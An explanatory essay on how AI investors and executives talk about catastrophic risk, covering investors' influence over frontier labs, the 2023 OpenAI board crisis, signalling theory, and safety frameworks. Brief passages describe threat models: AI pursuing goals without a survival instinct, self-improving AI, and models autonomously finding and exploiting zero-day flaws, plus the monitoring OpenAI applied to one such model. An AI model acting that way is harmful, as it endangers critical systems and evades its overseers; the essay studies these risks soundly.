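In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times asking companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". He warned that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, 2023). He wanted laboratories to spend more on alignment, cooperate and accept government oversight. He also suggested confining work on the most dangerous systems to a highly secure site, run by an intergovernmental body like the physics laboratory CERN. Under his plan, nobody could sell a system built there until its makers had proved it safe.

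Hogarth was a small shareholder in Anthropic. He credited it with having 42 per cent of its team working on alignment in 2021, but thought it was caught in the same race as everyone else. He said he would stop investing in companies that contributed to the race and keep funding alignment work and AI with narrow uses. That meant giving up possible profits, which few people who warn about AI have offered to do. But he did not say he would sell his Anthropic shares, and one investor's refusal has little effect on a company that others are eager to fund. Hogarth had found it hard to interest other investors in alignment, because venture capital rewarded faster progress in capabilities.

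Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had similar fears but concluded that he should invest in AI laboratories. He invested early in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and helped found the Future of Life Institute. The argument for such investments is that the laboratories will find money somewhere, so it is better if some of their shareholders worry about human extinction. The objection is that the money still pays for chips and researchers. Tallinn has acknowledged the problem, since another safety-minded laboratory is also another competitor.

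Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), thinks fears about AI are mistaken. *Why AI Will Save the World*, his June 2023 essay, describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other (Andreessen, 2023). He argued that AI doesn't have goals or want to kill anyone, because it is not alive and evolution never shaped it to fight for survival. This argument works better against the idea of vengeful robots than against Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on a survival instinct. For example, a chess program is not alive, but it protects its king because losing the king would stop it from winning.

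Andreessen also divided the people who wanted AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while the bootleggers made money from the ban. In AI, his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out new competitors. The comparison is useful because a law can have both kinds of supporter, so the fact that some would profit from it does not show that the sincere ones are wrong.

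Marc Andreessen accepted that one of the risks he discussed was real: AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes him rejecting a ban because AI, unlike plutonium, is made of "math and code" that anyone can obtain. That is true of small models, but the most capable ones also need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier for a government to find and count than code. According to the text on a16z's website, he also expected AI to reduce deaths in war by giving commanders better advice.

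Andreessen wrote the essay with politicians in mind. He thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023). In October he used stronger language, calling it "a form of murder" to impede AI in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as 404 Media reported. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted the manifesto's list of bad ideas, which included "existential risk" along with sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. The murder charge is based on the lives that AI might save through better medicine. But a delay would lose those lives only if developing AI faster doesn't end in disaster, which is the point in dispute.

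Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early backer of OpenAI, did not deny the risk altogether. At a conference in December 2023, he compared the chance of sentient AI killing everyone to that of an asteroid doing so, according to Robison (2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient…*). The comparison implies a probability several orders of magnitude below Amodei's estimate of two months earlier, though Amodei's covered more than machines acting alone, and Khosla gave no calculation. Khosla thought China a far greater danger, and predicted that whoever won the AI race would win the economic race. Reid Hoffman, another early investor in OpenAI, was milder at the same conference. He wanted people to pay attention to the risks, but thought it more important not to "fumble the future".

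### Investors against Anthropic

By 2026, much of the investors' criticism was about Anthropic. Bill Gurley, a veteran of the venture firm Benchmark, had complained of regulatory capture in AI since at least September 2023, when Fortune published *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by making compliance too expensive for small competitors. In May 2026, Gurley called Anthropic "one of the most aggressive lobbying startups of all time", according to Benzinga's *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software*.

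By then Gurley no longer thought that regulatory capture explained everything. In NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors*, he says he had never seen a company lead its field and criticise its own product so severely. His new explanation, the "Dr Frankenstein theory", is that some people at Anthropic are excited about building a species superior to humans. He based it partly on people he had met, whom he did not name, and partly on Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", pointing to a passage about an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people. Gurley treated the passage as a clue to the company's aims, though Amodei had raised the idea as a possibility.

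Gurley's two theories also differ on whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. They need not believe them if the company is exaggerating the danger to win favourable laws, but they do believe them if they think they are creating a god. DigitalToday noted that the controversy coincided with Anthropic's move towards a stock market listing. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document for a public sale of shares, on 1 June.

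David Sacks first accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" while he was the White House's AI adviser, a role he held from January 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026 he repeated the accusation in a post that Newcomer reproduced, adding that many people now agreed with him. Whether they are right depends largely on what a law requires. A licence that every developer must buy would favour Anthropic over a start-up, but a duty that applies only to the largest training runs would fall on Anthropic first.

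David Ulevitch, who runs a16z's fund for defence and industrial companies, raised a different objection while Amodei was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the government could use Anthropic's technology. In *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind* (Liz Hoffman, 2026), Ulevitch says that he would not want to be the person officials call for permission to carry out a command. He would leave such decisions to elected leaders, laws and public oversight. This is a reasonable principle for deciding who may use a working weapon. It is less useful for a model that doesn't work as intended, because the developer may be the first to know. Ulevitch's fund, which has $1.8 billion to invest, also does better when the companies it backs have good relations with the Pentagon.

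In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This is hearsay from unnamed people. Fortune (2026) reports that Baker took the remark as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government decide who gets access to very powerful AI. Amodei addressed the argument over concentrated power in a long post that weekend. According to Fortune (2026), he called it a false choice between regulation that leads to capture and distributing AI as widely as possible.

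### Investors' replies to the call for pacing

When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic. The Indian Express reported him saying that it would look like blackmail if they made their restraint depend on getting the regulations they preferred. He did agree that they should slow down if their unreleased models were dangerous. Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thought the appeal was self-serving. In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he argues that a slowdown would help the leaders because competitors were catching up. He added that talk of dangerous AI made good publicity before a share sale. These suspicions are hard to reconcile, since a company that promises buyers slower growth gives them a reason to pay less.

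Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management expected the companies to slow down only slightly, from 200 miles an hour to 195, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). His reason was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. Amodei's plan assumes the same dilemma and tries to escape it with common limits and outside inspection, so Munster's disagreement is about whether those would work.

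Several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 per cent after Amodei's comments, while the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike rose by nearly 14 per cent in a day. Munster thought the falls excessive, but they suggest that some shareholders took the proposal seriously and were less sure than he was that nothing would change. The falls don't show how much of a slowdown those shareholders expected, and they may also have been a response to President Trump's attacks on the proposal at the same time.

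### From the first cheque to a crisis

Investors exert influence first by choosing whom to fund, and a firm's choices can differ from what its partners write. According to Adekoya (2025), a16z and Sequoia invested in Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion and whose stated purpose is to develop superintelligence safely. Although a co-founder of a16z listed "existential risk" among his enemies, the firm funded a project built around that risk, presumably because it thought backing Ilya Sutskever, one of the project's founders, was a good investment.

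The next stage is due diligence, when investors examine a company before they pay. They normally look at its accounts, contracts, legal disputes and technology. They could also ask an AI developer for its tests of dangerous capabilities, its record of security incidents and the conditions under which it would stop training. This is the best time to ask, because the company has not yet received the money.

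The contract settles what the investor can do after investing. A board seat gives it a say in hiring and firing the chief executive and in approving large spending. Adekoya lists Anjney Midha, an a16z partner, on the boards of four AI companies, including the French developer Mistral. Such a director has ties to the fund but also owes legal duties to the company. Investors also commonly get the right to veto a sale of the company, a change to its charter, or a new class of shares that would be paid before theirs. These vetoes are meant to protect the investor's money, though an investor could also negotiate one over the release of a dangerous model.

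An investor can also pay in stages, as the company reaches milestones. Adekoya suggests making safety one of the milestones. For example, a fund could hold back a third of its money until outside evaluators have tested the company's safeguards. Even without such a clause, a company that needs new money every year has to keep investors willing to supply it.

These powers weaken as a company grows. Suppose a fund owns 20 per cent of a start-up, which then holds five more funding rounds, each issuing new shares equal to 15 per cent of the enlarged company. If the fund buys none of them, its stake falls to 20 × 0.85⁵, or about 8.9 per cent. Successful companies can also choose among investors. Evans (2026) reports in *31 June 2026* that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. If the valuation includes the new money, the round's investors together bought about 6.7 per cent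 of the company. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion. A fund that insisted on strict safety conditions for its share of the round would have been easy to replace.

Finally, investors can apply pressure in a crisis without needing a vote, by refusing further money, lobbying directors, threatening to sue, or offering jobs to the staff.

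### What frontier developers have left to investors

Frontier developers have given outside investors much less formal power than an ordinary start-up does. In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no right to choose the board's members. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors now own ordinary equity, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that gives it the power to elect a majority of the company's board.

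Venture investors have no power over Google DeepMind. Founders Fund invested early in DeepMind, but Google bought the lab in 2014. Anyone who wants to influence it as an owner now has to buy shares in its parent, Alphabet, where Google's founders hold shares with extra votes. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta.

These arrangements protect a company both from investors who want it to hurry and from investors like Tallinn who may want it to slow down. Altman has presented this protection as an advantage for safety. Ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports that he said in September 2026 that it would be unwise for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, and that a private company could make decisions that did not necessarily serve its business or its shareholders. He added that anyone who thought money would stop OpenAI from pausing did not understand the company properly.

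### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. In their announcement, the directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no example.

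The investors had very little formal power. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI had warned investors in their agreement to view their money in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did.

But Microsoft had computing power and could pay salaries. When talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed a letter threatening to go there unless the board resigned. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86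 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft's offer mattered because it meant the staff would lose little by leaving, since they could continue the same research with the same colleagues. It is much harder to tell whether investors alone could have reversed the decision, because the staff had several reasons to want Altman back. They were loyal to him, angry at the lack of an explanation and about to sell shares.

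In an opinion piece for The Information that week, Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' beliefs. He wrote that the board's "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors and nearly free tutors for everyone, under a headline that included the phrase "misplaced concern about existential risk". The following month he said the company was much better off than before, and Reid Hoffman called the dismissal a failure of board governance, as Robison reported. Both men had invested in OpenAI and were not present for the board's decision.

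Other accounts give safety a smaller or less direct role. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive during the crisis, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI later commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the company's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so the summary is partly the company's account of itself.

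Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in October 2025 in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit purpose. He said he had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever also recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission.

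These accounts can be reconciled. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them. The record therefore supports distrust as the immediate cause, and safety may be one reason the distrust mattered so much. Toner's reported answer suggests that the mission also affected how long the directors held out. None of this establishes that the board was trying to stop a dangerous model. Altman and D'Angelo ended up on opposite sides even though both had signed the extinction statement six months earlier.

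### What investors check before they invest

The most ambitious attempt to change how investors ordinarily work came in the same month as the crisis, when Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit with close ties to venture firms, published voluntary commitments for AI start-ups and the funds that back them. More than 30 venture firms signed. The commitments covered support from a company's leadership, openness with users, forecasts of risks and benefits, testing before release and continuing improvement. Investors could fulfil them largely by encouraging the companies they had invested in. The commitments were written for start-ups in general, most of which use another company's model and will never have to decide whether to train a dangerous one.

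A list of signatories can't show whether a fund has ever refused a deal or changed its terms because of what it signed. To get closer to what firms do, Adekoya reviewed publications and news from 2018 to 2025 on Sequoia, Kleiner Perkins, Founders Fund and a16z, and found that few venture firms have an explicit public policy on AI safety. AI companies made up about 60 per cent of Sequoia's new deals in 2023, up from 16 per cent the year before.

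Adekoya concludes that profit often outweighs voluntary safety measures, but the evidence for this is thin. Adekoya studied only four famous firms, which do not represent the industry, and inferred a firm's position from blog posts and press releases where it had no published policy. Even an excellent policy, or the lack of one, may not show whether a fund asks searching questions in private.

Investment memos and contracts from a broad sample of deals with AI developers would show how often investors asked about dangerous capabilities, and whether the answers ever changed the price, the terms or the decision to invest. Funds keep these documents confidential, so most of what outsiders know about investors and AI risk still comes from what investors choose to say.

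## When a public warning is evidence of intent

Executives and investors have a lot to gain or lose from whether people believe them, so outsiders need a way to judge how far to trust what they say. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what a listener should infer from a speaker who knows more than the listener and may have a reason to mislead. Outsiders mainly want to know whether an AI company is committed to safety, meaning that it would give up substantial profit to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

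### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a company with two openings, a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

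Companies want regulators, customers and recruits to believe they are committed to safety, whether or not they are. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, explains that cheap talk cannot distinguish between speakers who all want the same response. This suggests that a company's claim to care about safety doesn't show whether it does.

A warning is also a claim about the technology, and an executive's interests partly match the public's, since executives would die in a catastrophe too. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed communication between parties with partly matching interests in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and that under certain assumptions the listener does better as the two sides' preferences get closer.

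Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, and the public considers every value equally likely and wants precautions to match the danger. An executive knows the true value but wants precautions 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would hold back smaller rivals. The public can't trust exact figures, because the executive would inflate them, but it can trust a choice between "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. It would respond with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of those ranges. If the danger is 0.2, the executive wants precautions of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the executive truthfully says "low". The cutoff is 0.3 because at that level of danger the executive wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. With this much bias, the public could not trust a choice among three or more statements.

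If the executive instead wanted precautions 0.1 lower than the danger justified, the dividing line would move to 0.7, and "high" would indicate a greater danger. The public may therefore learn little more from an executive's exact probability of doom than that the executive is worried. How much weight that worry deserves depends on whether the executive benefits from alarming the public or calming it.

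### Costly signals

What people do can be informative even when what they say is not. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that education can be evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it costs able people less. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and an able worker is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less able worker y and the able worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else. The able worker studies if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, and the less able worker doesn't if 2 − y* is less than 1, so only the able worker studies when y* is between 1 and 2. Both would study if y* were lower, and neither would if it were higher.

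The same reasoning applies to a company that wants people to believe it is committed to safety. An act separates committed from uncommitted companies when

net cost to a committed company < benefit of being believed < net cost to an uncommitted company

Suppose that holding back a model would cost a company $2 billion in revenue, whether or not it is committed to safety, and that being believed is worth $1.5 billion in easier recruitment and customers' trust. A committed company also values the harm it may prevent at $1 billion. That reduces its net cost to $1 billion, which is less than the gain from being believed, so it holds the model back. An uncommitted company faces the full $2 billion, which is more than the gain, so it releases the model. These figures are invented, but they show why an act can be expensive without being informative. A rich company might endow a safety institute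 whatever it believes, if the boost to its reputation is worth more than the gift.

Spence also noted that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability but not another. A company that spends heavily on stopping hackers may do so because it takes misuse seriously or because it wants corporate customers. Neither motive is much evidence of how it would act if it feared losing control of a model.

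A warning can become a costly signal if it contains a promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "tying hands" for making a public commitment that the speaker would suffer for breaking. It distinguishes three other kinds of costly signal by when the sender bears the cost. Sunk costs come at the start, as when a developer builds facilities for testing models. Instalment costs come later, as when a developer submits to continuing verification. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender may recover them over time, as with investment in more interpretable models. Saying that AI could kill everyone doesn't tie the speaker's hands, because the statement is compatible with almost any conduct. A promise not to train a certain kind of model before outsiders have tested its predecessor does constrain a company, provided that someone can detect a breach and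 the company would suffer for it.

If outsiders can check a claim directly, the company may not need a costly signal. Sobel describes what happens when speakers can prove the truth and cannot lie. The speaker with the best news discloses it, then the one with the next best does so to avoid looking worse, and eventually listeners treat silence as bad news. A company that refused to let in embedded evaluators after its rivals had done so would invite the same suspicion. Some claims are harder to prove, though. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays well but can't prove that she is unable to play better, since she may be holding back. Developers have similar difficulty proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model that fails a test may still be able to do the task.

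### An invented example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Start with a 50 per cent chance that a company is committed, and suppose that 95 per cent of committed companies issue warnings about catastrophic risk, but so do 80 per cent of uncommitted ones. After a warning, the probability that the company is committed is

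(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54 per cent

Now suppose that 60 per cent of committed companies would withhold a profitable but dangerous model, while only 10 per cent of uncommitted ones would. Starting again from 50 per cent, a decision to withhold gives

(0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86 per cent

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups, which is 6 to 1 for withholding the model but only about 1.2 to 1 for the warning. Silence would lower the probability to 20 per cent, so it would count against a company more than a warning would count in its favour. If the company had the chance to withhold a dangerous model but released it, the probability would fall to about 31 per cent.

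Ten independent warnings would together be almost as strong evidence of a company's intent as withholding the model once. Repeated speeches by the same chief executive are weaker evidence, because a company that isn't committed to acting on its warnings will probably issue more if it finds one useful.

The result for withholding also assumes that the model would be profitable. If 40 per cent of uncommitted companies would hold back a model that customers didn't want, withholding it raises the probability that a company is committed to only 60 per cent. This is why it matters what OpenAI gave up when it held back a model in 2026.

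### Why a sincere executive may keep racing

In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) asks what it means for an executive to warn that a technology could be catastrophic while competing to make it more powerful. The executive may be a hypocrite, or may be sincere but caught in the prisoner's dilemma that Gene Munster saw in the industry. In a version with two companies, A and B, each chooses whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the payoff table, A's payoff comes first.

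| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs cover everything the chief executives care about, including the danger. Both would rather slow down together than race together. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2. An executive in this position can honestly say that the race is a mistake and still continue it.

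Talking does not solve the problem, because A's promise to slow down fails both tests that Farrell and Rabin apply to a promise in a game of this kind. The first is whether the speaker would want others to believe the promise only if it were true. A would want B to believe it either way, because A wants B to slow down whatever A intends to do. The second is whether the speaker would have a reason to keep the promise once others believed it. A would not, because A does best by racing against a slower rival.

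The payoffs might be different for someone who thinks a catastrophe would harm the winner too. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5. A now prefers to slow down if B does, but still prefers to race if B races, so trust could be enough for both to slow down and get 3 each. Economists disagree about how much talk helps here. Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate is still not credible, because even a player who means to break it wants the other to believe it. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would help the players cooperate a good deal.

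Competitive pressure to develop AGI quickly is a poor excuse for neglecting safety altogether, because a company can publish its failures or let outsiders inspect its work without losing much of its lead. Refusing to do even that is stronger evidence that its warnings are insincere than continuing to race is.

Enforcement would change the payoffs. With a penalty of more than 1 for racing, a company that races alone gets less than 3, and two companies that expect each other to slow down will both do so. A penalty above 2 makes slowing down the better choice even against a rival that races. The penalty must be larger if cheating is hard to detect, and must double if the chance of catching it is 50 per cent.

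Verification could help even without a fine, as long as the companies expect to keep competing. Suppose each company decides every month whether to race, and will race permanently once it catches the other racing. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first month and loses 1 in every later month, so a company that cares about the future has reason to keep the agreement. If the cheating stays hidden for six months, the company gains for six months before it loses anything. If that is long enough to build a system that ends the competition, it never loses anything. An agreement between AI developers is therefore most fragile when AI could improve itself quickly, and evaluators would then have to detect a breach within weeks.

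Farrell and Rabin describe similar reasoning in price collusion, where two firms each offer to produce less if the other does. Antitrust law discourages such conversations between competitors because they may work even if the promises are not credible in theory. AI laboratories that agreed to slow down would also be producing less, which helps explain why Amodei wanted government support and why Aidan Gomez called the plan a cartel.

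### The dispute over executives' motives

If executives sincerely fear AI, some should have said so before they could profit from it, and people without a financial interest should share their fear. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) offers evidence of both. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated superintelligence strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page exchange. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get organisations building AI to cooperate on safety. Musk agreed to give $10 million to AI safety after attending an early conference on the subject.

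For views from outside the companies, the essay cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. It says over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, but company marketing seems unlikely to explain why so many held this view. The essay also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That overstates Hinton's independence, since he worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn people about the technology.

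Some employees have risked or given up money to express their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that Coxon had worked there for only four months. Still, someone who thought the danger was exaggerated would have had good reason to stay. Such resignations are costly signals of the employees' beliefs, but the executives who stay have not given up money in this way.

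In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the people issuing warnings believe them, but says their sincerity is no reason for others to believe them too. He traces their views to the Rationalists, the intellectual community around Yudkowsky, and says almost everyone in AI safety belongs to it. If so, agreement among a hundred of its members is much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view independently.

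One person's sincerity also doesn't determine what a company does. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy adviser hired by Amodei, showed OpenAI's executives how a coalition of laboratories might prevent an arms race. As Hedley remembered it, Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because a technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of office tasks such as answering email. John Thickstun of Cornell University describes OpenAI's warnings as part of a campaign that began with its GPT-2 model in 2019. He says, in Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, that the implicit message is that OpenAI's technology is powerful, worth investing in and deserving of "privileged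 regulatory status".

If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect them to grow louder when companies needed investors. The timing in 2026 fits that pattern. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, like Michael Burry, links the warnings to coming share sales. It adds that a slowdown would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres. The earlier record fits less well, since Altman sounded calmest in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI also depended on investors' money.

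The companies' paid advertising doesn't frighten people either. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If companies show consumers a helpful assistant but tell investors about a world-changing power, then the hype explanation applies only to investors, and private investor presentations would be more useful evidence than another public essay.

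The best-known reply to the hype explanation is Lovely's December 2024 article in Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He argues that if talk of extinction served technology companies' interests, their leaders should be its keenest promoters. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and he found that Musk was the only current leader of a large technology firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders about the benefits of AI without mentioning extinction. Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction and called for regulation, but did not answer the question.

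In a reply below the essay, one reader pointed out that Satya Nadella had taken runaway AI seriously in February 2023, four months before the more relaxed remark that Lovely had used. Another suggested that companies' positions follow their market strategies, and quoted a paper on GitHub and OpenAI, which both have close ties to Microsoft. GitHub, which relies on open-source software, had argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI had argued that the most powerful models should not be open, and Microsoft stood to gain from both positions.

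The second reply shows a weakness in Lovely's argument. Amazon and Apple have little need to persuade anyone that AI will transform the world, because they sell many other things, but a lab that sells only AI and spends billions before making a profit does need to persuade investors of this. The tech giants' silence is therefore evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it doesn't show that hype is useless to OpenAI or Anthropic. The pattern Lovely described has also weakened since 2024, as Alexandr Wang's warning from inside Meta shows.

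If companies issued warnings to achieve regulatory capture, meaning laws that shut out competitors, we would expect them to support binding safety rules, especially rules that small developers can't afford to follow. Lovely points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which he considers the first real attempt at such rules in the United States. He thinks executives softened their language as their companies grew partly because they feared regulation.

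A company might still oppose one law and want another that suits it better. Altman wrote in his February 2015 blog post that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He had no AI company to protect then, but any developer that considers itself one of the good guys could use that principle to justify rules that favour it. Testing for regulatory capture requires comparing companies' warnings with the details of the laws they support and the money they spend on lobbying.

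**Recruitment.** Warnings may attract researchers who want to work on the danger. If this were the main motive, one would expect companies to direct warnings at those researchers and to stress them most when staff were hard to find. About a dozen OpenAI employees left with Amodei and his sister Daniela to start Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. Their move shows that concern about the danger can influence where talented people work, but not that anyone expressed it in order to recruit. In Lovely's view, companies no longer needed fear to attract engineers by 2024, if they ever had. Recruiting this way is also risky, because people who join to prevent a catastrophe may resign in public when they think their employer is causing one.

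A company might publicise a danger to protect itself from liability, so that it can later say it warned people. If so, we would expect precise warnings in contracts, user instructions and investor filings, where lawyers can rely on them. Interviews and essays about extinction fit this explanation badly, because customers can't learn from them which uses of a product are unsafe, and a claimant could quote them to show that the company knew about the danger and carried on. The explanation is much more plausible for the risk section of an S-1, because shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a serious danger.

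## Safety frameworks, voluntary commitments and how well companies keep them

Unlike a general warning about AI, a frontier safety framework is meant to commit a company to specific actions. It is a set of published rules that link dangerous capabilities in the company's models to safeguards the company must have in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes such frameworks as commitments in which a developer announces in advance what it will test for, what result would count as dangerous and what it will then do, ideally before it has a finished model that would be expensive to hold back.

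### From a worry to a rule

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* begins with five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. There must be a plausible path from AI to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be "severe" by OpenAI's definition, and either immediate or impossible to repair. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

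The criteria also leave out some harms. The first version of the framework, from 2023, covered how well models can persuade people, but the 2025 version dropped this. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion needs society-wide remedies and doesn't fit a framework for severe harm. It handles the problem through its product rules, which forbid using its models for political campaigning. But criteria designed for sudden disasters tend to miss harm that builds up slowly, however large it becomes.

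OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. A model is "Critical" if, without human help beyond a general goal, it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems or devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on such targets. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's makers do not yet know about.

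OpenAI runs automated tests before each major release and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as having outside experts examine the model. It treats any single result as a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone with better tools may get more out of it. The final finding is a judgement on all the evidence, so a high score does not automatically mean that the model has reached the threshold.

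A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, and the leadership decides.

### The Critical rule and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

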